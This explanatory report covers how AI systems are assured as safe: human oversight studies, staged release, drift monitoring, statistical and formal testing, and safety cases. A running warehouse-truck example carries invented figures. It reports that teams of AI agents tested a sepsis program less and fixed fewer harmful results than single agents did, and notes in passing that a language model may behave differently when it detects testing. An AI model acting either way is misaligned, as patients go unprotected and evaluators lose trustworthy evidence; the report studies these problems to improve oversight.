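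Most of this evidence comes from experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, which reveal little about how people oversee AI at work. Doctors may be more careful with a real patient than with a written case, but they will often have less time. European regulators don't relax the rules because a person reviews a system's outputs. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system stays high-risk despite such review, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026).

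### Where people and AI work well together

The best evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

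Breast cancer screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse. It also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

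The trial shows that AI can improve a process run by people. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search the literature on experiments with generative AI and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). But in the 171 results that also covered AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The researchers themselves checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, but their 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found the same pattern.

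*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access to the model apparently didn't make full use of its advice.

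Adding a human reviewer to an AI that is better than the reviewer can make the average decision worse. The system may still be safer, because an average counts minor and fatal errors equally. A reviewer who spoils some ordinary decisions but prevents a rare fatal one may be worth having. The harm a reviewer can do also depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. Someone who can only stop a truck, or send a scan for a second reading, can cause delays but can't overrule a correct warning.

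Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. They call this analysis exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too. But the finding fits the Swedish trial, in which the AI determined how much attention each scan needed and the radiologists made the diagnosis.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs enough time to notice a problem and act. Suppose one supervisor watches the camera images from 50 trucks and can stop any of them. If each truck meets two people an hour and the network misses 1 in 10,000, the supervisor will face a dangerous miss about once every 100 hours and have a second or two to react. Hardly anyone could do this reliably. The supervisor would be more useful for slower decisions, such as taking a truck out of service after several odd stops.

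Overseers also need information that helps them tell good outputs from bad ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, its recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, and saw a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings were averaged across three language models from different families, so they could fail on cases that mislead all three models.

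A clearer display doesn't always make human oversight more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of AI agents. With a standard display of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. That added confidence could even increase the risk.

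*Authority* means that the overseer can act without first persuading someone else. The AI Act requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A shift supervisor who is formally allowed to stop the trucks, but has to justify every lost pallet to the site manager, will probably wait too long to do so.

Overseers need practice both in judging the AI and in doing the work without it. Walter (2023) cites an experiment in which feedback on past outcomes improved participants' decisions and their ability to identify bias. Experience in the field also seems to help. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with 20 radiology residents in which those with more training had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), though the sample is too small to estimate the size of the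 effect precisely.

Relying on AI could also erode the skills that an overseer needs. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, found no such loss. The experienced endoscopists found at least one larger polyp in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and in 27.2% afterwards. The confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so the study makes a large loss of skill less likely but doesn't rule it out.

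Providers can test human oversight in the same way as other measures. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, proposes randomised trials for each high-risk use to find out whether people can use good advice and reject bad advice. It argues that if people can't prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in that form. Providers could plant known errors, as in the trials with physicians, to measure what share reviewers catch, then use this figure in their risk estimates instead of assuming that review works.

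### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Groups of people sometimes overlook a danger because everyone expects somebody else to deal with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar *diffusion of responsibility* in teams of AI agents. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which to favour.

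The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, using the same Claude model for every agent in each comparison. The team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but by only about 5 and 1 with two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, the gaps were 3 to 17 points.

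Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several changes to the team. A *safety lead* was a programmer responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any part of it. A *safety document* was a specification the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table gives the gain in safety score over the unchanged team, in percentage points, pooled across five models.

| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
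|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | +26 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | +15 | +5 |
| Safety lead and document | +32 | +8.5 |
| Group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24 | +12 |

The teams came reliably close to the single agent only when they had both the lead and the document, and even then they fell short with one model on the recommender. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems.

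In the transcripts, agents in teams tested the complete sepsis program less often, noticed fewer harmful results, and were less likely to fix those they noticed, which may explain the gap between teams and single agents. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84% of that gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the recommender. The safety document hardly changed these behaviours. It seems to have made the agents more cautious in general, which may be why it worked well together with a lead.

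The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so the analysis can't prove that they caused the gap. A program that treats more patients catches more sepsis but costs more, so the safety scores partly measure which goal a team favoured. All the models were from one company. Still, a developer who uses a team of agents has good reason to make one of them explicitly responsible for the whole result, and to test the team instead of relying on tests of a single agent.

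### Release in stages and monitoring

In a *staged release*, the provider starts with a few users or sites and expands only if the system meets conditions set beforehand. The truck's provider could begin with two trucks in one warehouse, then equip all the trucks there, then sell to others. An updated network can first run in *shadow mode*, in which it processes the camera images but doesn't control the brakes. Meanwhile, engineers compare its detections with the old network's.

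Injuries are too rare to guide these decisions. With the keep-out rule at 90% compliance and no scanner, 50 trucks that each run 4,000 hours a year would cause 0.4 injuries a year. The provider therefore has to count more frequent events that precede an injury.

Encounters are the easiest to count. When all 50 trucks are running, they will meet about 10 people an hour at 90% compliance and 30 an hour at 70%, so a drop in compliance would show up in the logs within a day. Changes in the network's accuracy take much longer to notice. The network would miss about four people in the fleet's 40,000 encounters a year. If winter coats made it miss people five times as often, it would miss 20 a year, or one every two to three weeks.

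The provider can find many of these misses by logging each time the scanner stops the truck for a person the network didn't detect. The log won't include cases where the scanner also missed the person, which are the most likely to cause injury.

*Drift* is a change in the conditions of use that makes a model less accurate over time. The inputs may change, as when workers put on winter coats, or the correct answer for a given input may change, as when a bank's past data no longer predict who will repay a loan. Software can quickly detect that images have become darker, but this doesn't prove that the network is making more errors. To measure errors, someone has to establish the correct answers, for example by labelling a random sample of images every week.

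Monitoring depends on good records. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on logging, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, including changes in sensor readings, accuracy and data quality. If a harm is irreversible, the provider has to keep the logs until people can identify the harm, which could take years for a missed tumour.

CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management uses the AI Act's definition of a *serious incident*. The definition covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't cover a near miss, such as when the scanner stops a truck just in front of a worker. Near misses are much more common than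 injuries and often have the same causes, so a provider that collects only serious incidents will learn about the problem with the dark coat only after a serious incident.

### Changes within approved limits

If monitoring reveals drift, developers can retrain the model, but this changes the product that a regulator has approved. A medical device maker may need a new approval for each significant change, which can delay useful updates. In the United States, manufacturers can avoid these repeated approvals by submitting a *predetermined change control plan* with the device for the Food and Drug Administration to review both.

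The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make. It contains a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The manufacturer can then make these changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

For the program that sorts chest scans by urgency, the plan might allow the maker to retrain it twice a year on images from new types of scanner (these figures are also invented). Each new version would have to detect at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a test set that the developers haven't seen, and perform no more than two points worse than the approved version for any age group. If a version failed, the hospital would keep the old one. Extending the program to children or to a different disease would be outside the plan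 and need a new application.

The plan has to compare each version with the one the regulator approved, not only with the previous one. Otherwise, ten updates that each lost one percentage point would all pass, although together they made the program ten points worse.

The AI Act allows something similar. Under its definition, which CEN's draft repeats, a change is a *substantial modification* only if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The truck's provider could plan to retrain the network every autumn with images of people in winter clothes and specify in advance which tests the new version must pass. The provider couldn't use the same plan to send the truck into the yard, where rain, slopes and other vehicles would create hazards that the original analysis didn't cover.

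## How much testing is enough?

The risk estimate for the warehouse truck assumes that the network misses 1 person in 10,000 and that the scanner fails 1 time in 100. These figures are invented, like all the others for the truck, but a real provider also starts from assumed failure rates and has to test them. The amount of testing depends mostly on how small a rate the provider wants to demonstrate. Tests on a track could check the network's miss rate in three weeks, but would take thousands of years to check the whole truck's injury rate.

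### From a hazard to a test

To test for a hazard, the provider turns it into a *safety requirement*. For example, the truck must detect anyone in its path early enough to stop, in any posture and clothing that the operational design domain covers. The provider then chooses a *metric*, which measures how well the system meets the requirement, and a *threshold*, the worst value it will accept.

One metric for a detector is the share of encounters in which it still hasn't found the person when the truck reaches its stopping distance. This is a better metric than the share of people it finds in single images, because the truck takes many images of the same person as it approaches. Missing the person in one image does no harm if the detector finds them in the next, and finding them is useless if the truck can no longer stop.

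The same steps work for harm to fundamental rights, as the hiring program shows (its threshold is also invented).

| | Truck | Hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The network may fail to detect a person | The program may wrongly reject people from one ethnic group more often |
| Requirement | Detect anyone in the path early enough to stop | Treat suitable applicants from every group equally well |
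| Metric | Share of encounters with no detection by the stopping distance | Rate of wrongful rejections in each group |
| Threshold | 1 in 10,000 | 2% in every group |
| Test | Staged encounters with dummies | Past applications that several recruiters have judged independently |

Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires providers to set metrics and probabilistic thresholds before testing, but it doesn't specify any values. A probabilistic threshold is a number such as "1 in 10,000 encounters", not a general description such as "detects people reliably".

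The provider writes these choices into a *test plan*, which CEN-CENELEC define as a detailed description of the test objectives and the means and schedule for achieving them. The plan is part of the risk management file. For the truck, a useful plan would record the exact version of the network, what counts as a miss, how the testers choose postures, clothes and lighting, how many encounters they will stage, how many misses they will allow, and what happens if the truck fails. A completion report summarises the results. Under CEN-CENELEC's definition, this report may include statistical analysis but does not have to, though a provider can hardly compare results with a probabilistic threshold without it.

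Some legal requirements are easier to check through documents than through tests. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's requirements into verification activities and sorts them into controls, which examine processes and safeguards, and tests, which measure behaviour. Each activity applies to the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product. For technical robustness, the list includes tests such as exposing the system to extreme loads and injecting faults, but all seven activities for human oversight are controls. An assessor who follows the list will therefore confirm that a person can take over from the AI, but will not measure how often people do so in time.

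### The ISO/IEC series on testing AI

ISO and IEC are writing the 42119 series of technical specifications on testing AI. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (November 2025) explains how to apply the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI systems. Its approach is risk-based, meaning that a system's risks determine which tests it needs. It adds specialised tests for data quality and for models, as well as measures of *coverage*, which is how much of what could be tested has been tested.

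The other parts are less advanced. Part 3 will give guidance on formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Its first draft went back to the committee in October 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and its second entered the approval stage in February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3*, 2026). Part 7 will cover *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and Part 8 will cover systems that generate text. Both are approved projects at an early stage (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*; ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*).

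### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose the network misses a person with probability *p* at each encounter, and the encounters are independent of each other. The chance of getting through *n* encounters without a miss is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than *p*, the provider chooses *n* so that a network with that miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

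(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For *p* = 10⁻⁴, the exact answer is 29,956 encounters without a miss. One truck would need nearly 15,000 hours to meet that many in ordinary use, at two encounters an hour. A test track that staged an encounter every minute would need about 500 hours, or three weeks of testing day and night.

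If the network misses one person, the provider can still demonstrate the same rate with a longer test. The condition now also includes the chance of exactly one miss:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This gives about 47,400 encounters. With two misses it takes about 63,000.

The provider has to choose the number of allowed misses in advance. If it plans 29,956 encounters but extends the test to 47,400 after seeing one miss, a network with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. A provider that started again after each failed test would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even if the network hadn't improved. This is a good reason for the Act's rule on thresholds, but a threshold alone doesn't prevent a provider from extending or repeating tests. The test plan also needs a stopping rule, and the provider has to keep the records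 of failed tests.

A network that is exactly as good as the provider assumed has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance of passing the test that allows no misses, a network would have to miss no more than about 1 person in 284,000. If the test instead covered 47,400 encounters and allowed one miss, a miss rate of 1 in 89,000 would be enough. A longer test is therefore often worth its cost to a provider whose product is good but imperfect.

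The same formula gives the amount of testing a provider would need to demonstrate the least demanding failure rate for each safety integrity level by testing alone. The hours are for a function that runs continuously.

| Safety integrity level | Function needed at most once a year: uses without a failure | Continuous function: hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 300,000 (34 years) |
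| 2 | 299 | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 2,995 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 29,956 | 300 million (34,000 years) |

An emergency stop is much easier to test than a controller that runs all day, because testers can trigger it as often as they like, but passing such a test wouldn't by itself earn it a safety integrity level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing to validate level 4 software, but also acknowledges that demonstrating extremely low failure rates this way is very difficult.

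### Where direct testing becomes impossible

The truck's criterion is 10⁻⁷ injuries an hour. Showing directly that the truck meets it would take about 30 million hours of operation without an injury, or some 3,400 years for one truck running non-stop. Fifty trucks that each ran 4,000 hours a year would need 150 years. The test would also expose the warehouse's workers to trucks not yet shown to be safe. Trucks that only just met the criterion would injure three people on average during the test.

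Driverless cars have the same problem. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

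If deaths do occur, estimating their rate takes far longer. Estimating a rate to within a fraction δ of its value, with 95% confidence, requires about (1.96/δ)² failures. A precision of 20% requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Injuries require less driving because they are more common. At the reported human rate of 77 per 100 million miles, the minimum is about 4 million miles. Test driving can therefore provide some evidence about injuries before a car goes on sale, but very little about deaths.

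Researchers had described these limits for conventional software long before driverless cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

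Even if developers fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate the improvement, testing may take too long. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. But by extrapolation, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

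Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain why testing has diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so they take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. In a command and control system, the average time between failures rose by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose by a factor of almost 12. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

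Testing is still useful despite these results. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is important for showing that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli's calculations suggest that testing can be practical for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their one-in-a-billion target would take only 1.3 years. The program that sorts chest scans could process years of archived scans in a few days, but doctors would first have to establish the correct answer for each one.

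For the truck, the provider can test the network's miss rate directly but not the injury rate. It has to infer the injury rate from the miss rate, and every method of doing so adds an assumption.

### Dividing the claim among components

Suppose the provider wants to show that the network and the scanner together miss no more than 1 person in a million. Testing the pair directly would take 3 million encounters. But testing them separately takes only 29,956 trials to show that the network misses no more than 1 in 10,000, and 299 to show that the scanner misses no more than 1 in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in a million.

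This saves 99% of the work but assumes that the two devices fail independently. If the scanner also fails on 1 in 10 of the network's misses, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 92,000, which is 11 times higher than under independence, and testing the devices separately would not reveal this. Combining two claims that each hold with 95% confidence also lowers the guaranteed confidence that both hold to 90%.

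Butler and Finelli object that engineers can't confirm by experiment that extremely rare failures are independent, and that the arguments for assuming independence are too weak. They discuss programs written by separate teams for the same task, but their objection applies equally to a camera and a laser scanner viewing the same pile of pallets.

At the truck's more modest rates, the provider can at least look for shared failures by collecting cases in which the network misses a person and checking whether the scanner detects that person. If the scanner succeeded in all of 26 such cases, the provider could conclude with 95% confidence that the scanner fails in no more than about 11% of the network's misses, which is the pessimistic figure from the risk calculation. At the assumed miss rate, collecting 26 misses would take about 260,000 encounters. Engineers can find misses much faster by staging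 situations in which they know the network struggles, but then they have to assume that these misses are typical of the others.

### Using earlier evidence

A Bayesian analysis can shorten the test by starting from what engineers already believe. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the network is good and misses 1 person in 100,000, and a 10% chance that it is bad and misses 1 in 5,000. Each encounter without a miss makes it slightly less likely that the network is bad. After about 3,900 such encounters, that probability falls below 5%, so the test is about an eighth as long as before.

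The engineers need fewer encounters only because of their initial confidence. A sceptic who considered both possibilities equally likely would need about 15,500. Someone who thought the miss rate might also be 1 in 12,000 would need many more, because a network with that rate is hard to distinguish from a good one. The provider should therefore record where its initial probabilities come from, and someone who doesn't benefit from a short test should check them.

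Good initial evidence could include results from an earlier version of the network or from a similar truck, if the provider can show that they still apply. Expert opinion is harder to use. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert opinion to remain important because some uncertainty about a safety claim is practically unavoidable, and they propose a formal treatment of how confident an expert is. This confidence matters even when it is high. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a device fails at most once in 100,000 uses. If the expert is wrong, the device could in the worst case fail every time. The probability that it fails on its next use could therefore be as high as about 1%, a thousand times the rate the expert gave.

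### Simulation and rare events

A simulator can run faster than real time and on many computers at once. If 1,000 computers each simulated the warehouse at 100 times normal speed, they would get through 30 million hours in less than two weeks without endangering anyone. The provider then has to assume that the simulator reproduces whatever makes the network fail. A simulated coat that reflects slightly more light than real wool could hide the problem. Engineers can check this assumption by staging simulated encounters on a test track and comparing the results, but they can stage only a small share of them.

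In scenario-based testing, the provider doesn't simulate ordinary shifts but divides encounters into types, tests each type and weights the results by how often it occurs:

P(miss) = Σ P(scenario) × P(miss in that scenario)

Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 involves a crouching worker in a dark coat, and the network misses 1 in 20 of these workers but only 1 in 20,000 other people. Each group then contributes about 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the total miss rate of about 1 in 10,000, so about half of all misses come from 0.1% of encounters.

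*Rare-event sampling* uses this by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for the difference afterwards. In 5,000 simulated encounters with crouching workers in dark coats, the network would miss about 250. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, this is enough to estimate the miss rate to within about 12%. Multiplying that rate by 1/1,000, the frequency of these encounters, gives their contribution to the total miss rate. The provider would need about 5 million ordinary random encounters to observe as many of these misses. However, the provider has to know which situations are dangerous and how often they occur. If it has overlooked people carrying large boxes, the estimate can be precise but wrong.

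Another method divides the path to an accident into stages. The simulator saves every run in which the truck comes fairly close to an undetected person, restarts many runs from that point, saves those that come even closer, and so on. If one run in ten passes each of four stages, 1,000 runs per stage can give a rough estimate of the probability of an event that happens once in 10,000 runs. This works well for accidents that develop gradually, such as skidding on a wet floor. It helps less with the dark coat, because the earlier stages don't make a missed detection more likely.

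Testers can also look for failures without estimating how often they occur. Six attributes with five values each have 15,625 combinations, but 25 well-chosen ones include every pair of values, and 125 include every set of three. One of the 125 would have a crouching posture, a dark coat and dim light together, provided these attributes are on the list. Testing it once probably wouldn't reveal the problem, since the network detects 19 of 20 such workers. The testers would have to test each combination 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, or 7,375 encounters in all. That is a quarter of the number needed for the zero-failure test, and much more likely to show the developers what they need to fix.

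### Adversarial and metamorphic tests

*Adversarial testing* searches for failures. A program might change the light, the pose and the coat step by step, each time keeping the change that most lowers the network's confidence that a person is present. It can also look for tiny changes to individual pixels that mislead the network. Any failure it finds is real, at least in the simulator, and developers can learn from it.

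But the number of failures found doesn't give a failure rate. If a search makes the network fail in 12 of 1,000 attempts, the network may still do much better in the warehouse, where nobody chooses the workers' clothes to confuse it. If the search finds nothing, the network may be robust or the search may have been poor. The provider can make a clean result more convincing by planting a known weakness in a copy of the network and checking that the search finds it. A language model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently.

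Most tests also need somebody to establish the correct answer, which can take much longer than running the system, as Butler and Finelli point out. *Metamorphic testing* avoids this by checking how answers relate to each other. If the network detects a person in an image, it should still do so when the tester mirrors the image, darkens it slightly or changes the colour of the person's coat. If the answers differ, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody has labelled the images.

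The tester has to be sure that the change to the image shouldn't affect the answer. Darkening the image too much, for example, could make the worker invisible to anybody. A network that misses the worker in both versions will pass, because the test checks only that the answers are consistent. Metamorphic tests are therefore useful for finding errors in large collections of unlabelled images, such as the truck's own recordings, but they can't replace a test with known answers.

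### Formal verification

Testing checks individual inputs, whereas *formal verification* proves that a property holds for every input in a given set. For a neural network, the set is usually all the images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount at each pixel, and the property is that the network's answer stays the same.

Many tools work by calculating the range of values that each neuron in the network can output. For example, if a neuron computes 2*a* − *b* and replaces any negative result by zero, and *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool does this for every neuron in one layer, uses the results as input ranges for the next, and checks whether any output in the last range would mean "no person". If none would, it has proved the property. If some would, the property may still hold, because the ranges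 become wider than necessary from layer to layer. The tool then has to split the problem into smaller cases, such as one in which a neuron's result is negative and one in which it isn't. With 300 such neurons there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, so tools need ways to rule out most of them without checking each one.

Early successes involved networks of about that size, which gave collision warnings to aircraft from five input numbers. Later tools proved properties of image classifiers with millions of parameters, though usually only for very small changes to each image. Some detectors that a truck might use are small enough for these tools, but the proof would cover only small changes to images the engineers already have. It could show that slight camera noise never makes the network miss a particular worker, but not that the network will detect the next worker in a dark coat, because nobody can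 mathematically define the set of all images of people. For a language model, engineers would also need a mathematical definition of a harmful answer.

Statistical methods can replace the proof with an estimate, for instance by testing random changes to an image and applying the zero-failure rule to the results. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026), a draft published by BSI, covers such methods. Formal verification is more useful for the simple parts around the network, such as the supervisor that limits the truck's speed, because engineers can write down the supervisor's rule completely.

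### Why good results can mislead

The zero-failure rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the truck's testers used only upright dummies, they would measure a miss rate of about 1 in 20,000, half the true figure. Tests that were realistic in summer could also be unrealistic by January. If crouching workers in dark coats then made up 1 in 100 encounters instead of 1 in 1,000, the overall miss rate would rise to about 1 in 1,800 without any change to the network. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that engineers had no method for predicting reliability in one environment from test results in another. A provider that sells the truck to a cold store therefore can't assume that results from a heated warehouse still apply.

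The tests also have to be independent. Suppose 30 volunteers each walk past the truck 1,000 times without changing clothes. If the network's errors depend mainly on clothing and build, each volunteer's later walks add little information to the first. The test then has effectively 30 independent trials rather than 30,000, and even a perfect result only shows that the miss rate is below about 10%.

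*Leaked test items* are test items that developers have also used for training, often by accident. A camera recording contains many nearly identical images, so if a developer splits them at random between the training and test sets, the network will have trained on a near-copy of almost every test image. If it has memorised half of the test items, its measured error rate will be half its true rate. Language models are especially prone to leakage because their training data includes much of the public internet, where people also publish test questions. Developers can reduce leakage by splitting the data by recording, site or date instead of by image, and by keeping some test items secret.

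Retraining creates a different problem, because the old test results come from a network that no longer exists. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. In their view, confidence in a repair can come only from running the program for a long time without a failure. If the truck's provider retrains the network every autumn, it strictly speaking needs another 29,956 encounters each time.

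Replaying recordings from earlier tests is much cheaper and will reveal many new errors. But if the developers keep adjusting the network until it passes, the recordings gradually become training data. The provider can limit this by keeping a separate set of recordings for the final decision and replacing it after a few uses. Fewer updates would also help, since each one needs its own evidence.

### High averages and low reliability

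Average accuracy doesn't show whether errors are spread across questions or always occur on the same ones. One model might have a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, while another always answers 97% of the questions correctly and always fails on the rest. Both score 97% on a single try, but if they must answer the same question correctly four times in a row, the first succeeds in 89% of cases and the second in 97%. This matters for design because repeating the question and taking a majority vote can correct the first model's errors but not the second's.

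*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency in 18 models from leading AI companies. The benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related variants. A model's usual score is the share of questions it answers correctly on a single try, but the paper also reports how often a model was right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

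The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every try, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores between 80.5% and 92.4%. All five could produce a correct answer in every family at least once, so their remaining errors came largely from inconsistency. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, and it was much larger for weaker models.

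Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text. This matters for any system that uses such a model to interpret camera images, because longer reasoning can't recover what the model failed to see.

The percentages don't show how often these models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately collected weak spots. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries. To avoid leaks, they wrote new questions and published only about 20% of them. The benchmark is also small by the standards of safety testing. Even a perfect score on all 544 questions would only show that a model's error rate on questions of this kind is below about 0.6%, or 2.2% if each family counts as one independent trial.

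A good average can hide poor performance in one group or situation, so a provider can set a threshold for each important one, as in the hiring program's limit of 2% for every ethnic group. The zero-failure rule then applies to each group separately. If the program wrongly rejects none of 50 suitable applicants from a minority, the provider has only shown that the group's error rate is below 5.8%. Demonstrating 2% would take 149 suitable applicants without an error, and the provider may have to collect applications from several employers to find that many.

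## How do analysis, measures and tests add up to a safety case?

The provider of the warehouse truck now has a list of hazards, a criterion for acceptable risk, two protective measures and a set of test results. None of these alone shows that the truck is safe enough to sell. A test report on the network doesn't cover the gates, for example, and the hazard list contains no failure rates. A *safety case* connects such documents in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

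### Claims, arguments, evidence and context

A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the network misses no more than 1 person in 10,000". *Evidence* is a record that supports a claim, such as a test report. An *argument* explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. *Context* gives the conditions under which the claim should hold. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a claim about the truck covers an unheated warehouse in January.

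Engineers often draw safety cases in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main symbols. A rectangle contains a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A circle refers to an item of evidence, and a parallelogram describes how smaller claims support a larger one. The other three are for context, assumptions and justifications. Arrows with solid heads lead from a claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads lead to its context. The arrows must never form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

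An assumption in GSN is an "intentionally unsubstantiated" statement. It applies to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches it, so one doubtful assumption can weaken many claims. GSN makes assumptions easy to find, but SCSC points out that using the notation doesn't establish that the argument is true.

### A safety case for the truck

The table sets out a short safety case for one hazard, that the network may fail to detect a person in the truck's path. All the figures are invented, as before.

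| Element | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Missed detections cause no more than 10⁻⁷ injuries an hour | Claims 1 to 4 and the assumption |
| Context | The truck moves pallets indoors, on a dry and level floor, with the main lights on and gates on the aisles | Intended purpose and operational design domain |
| Strategy | Multiply the steps of the risk scenario | Hazard analysis |
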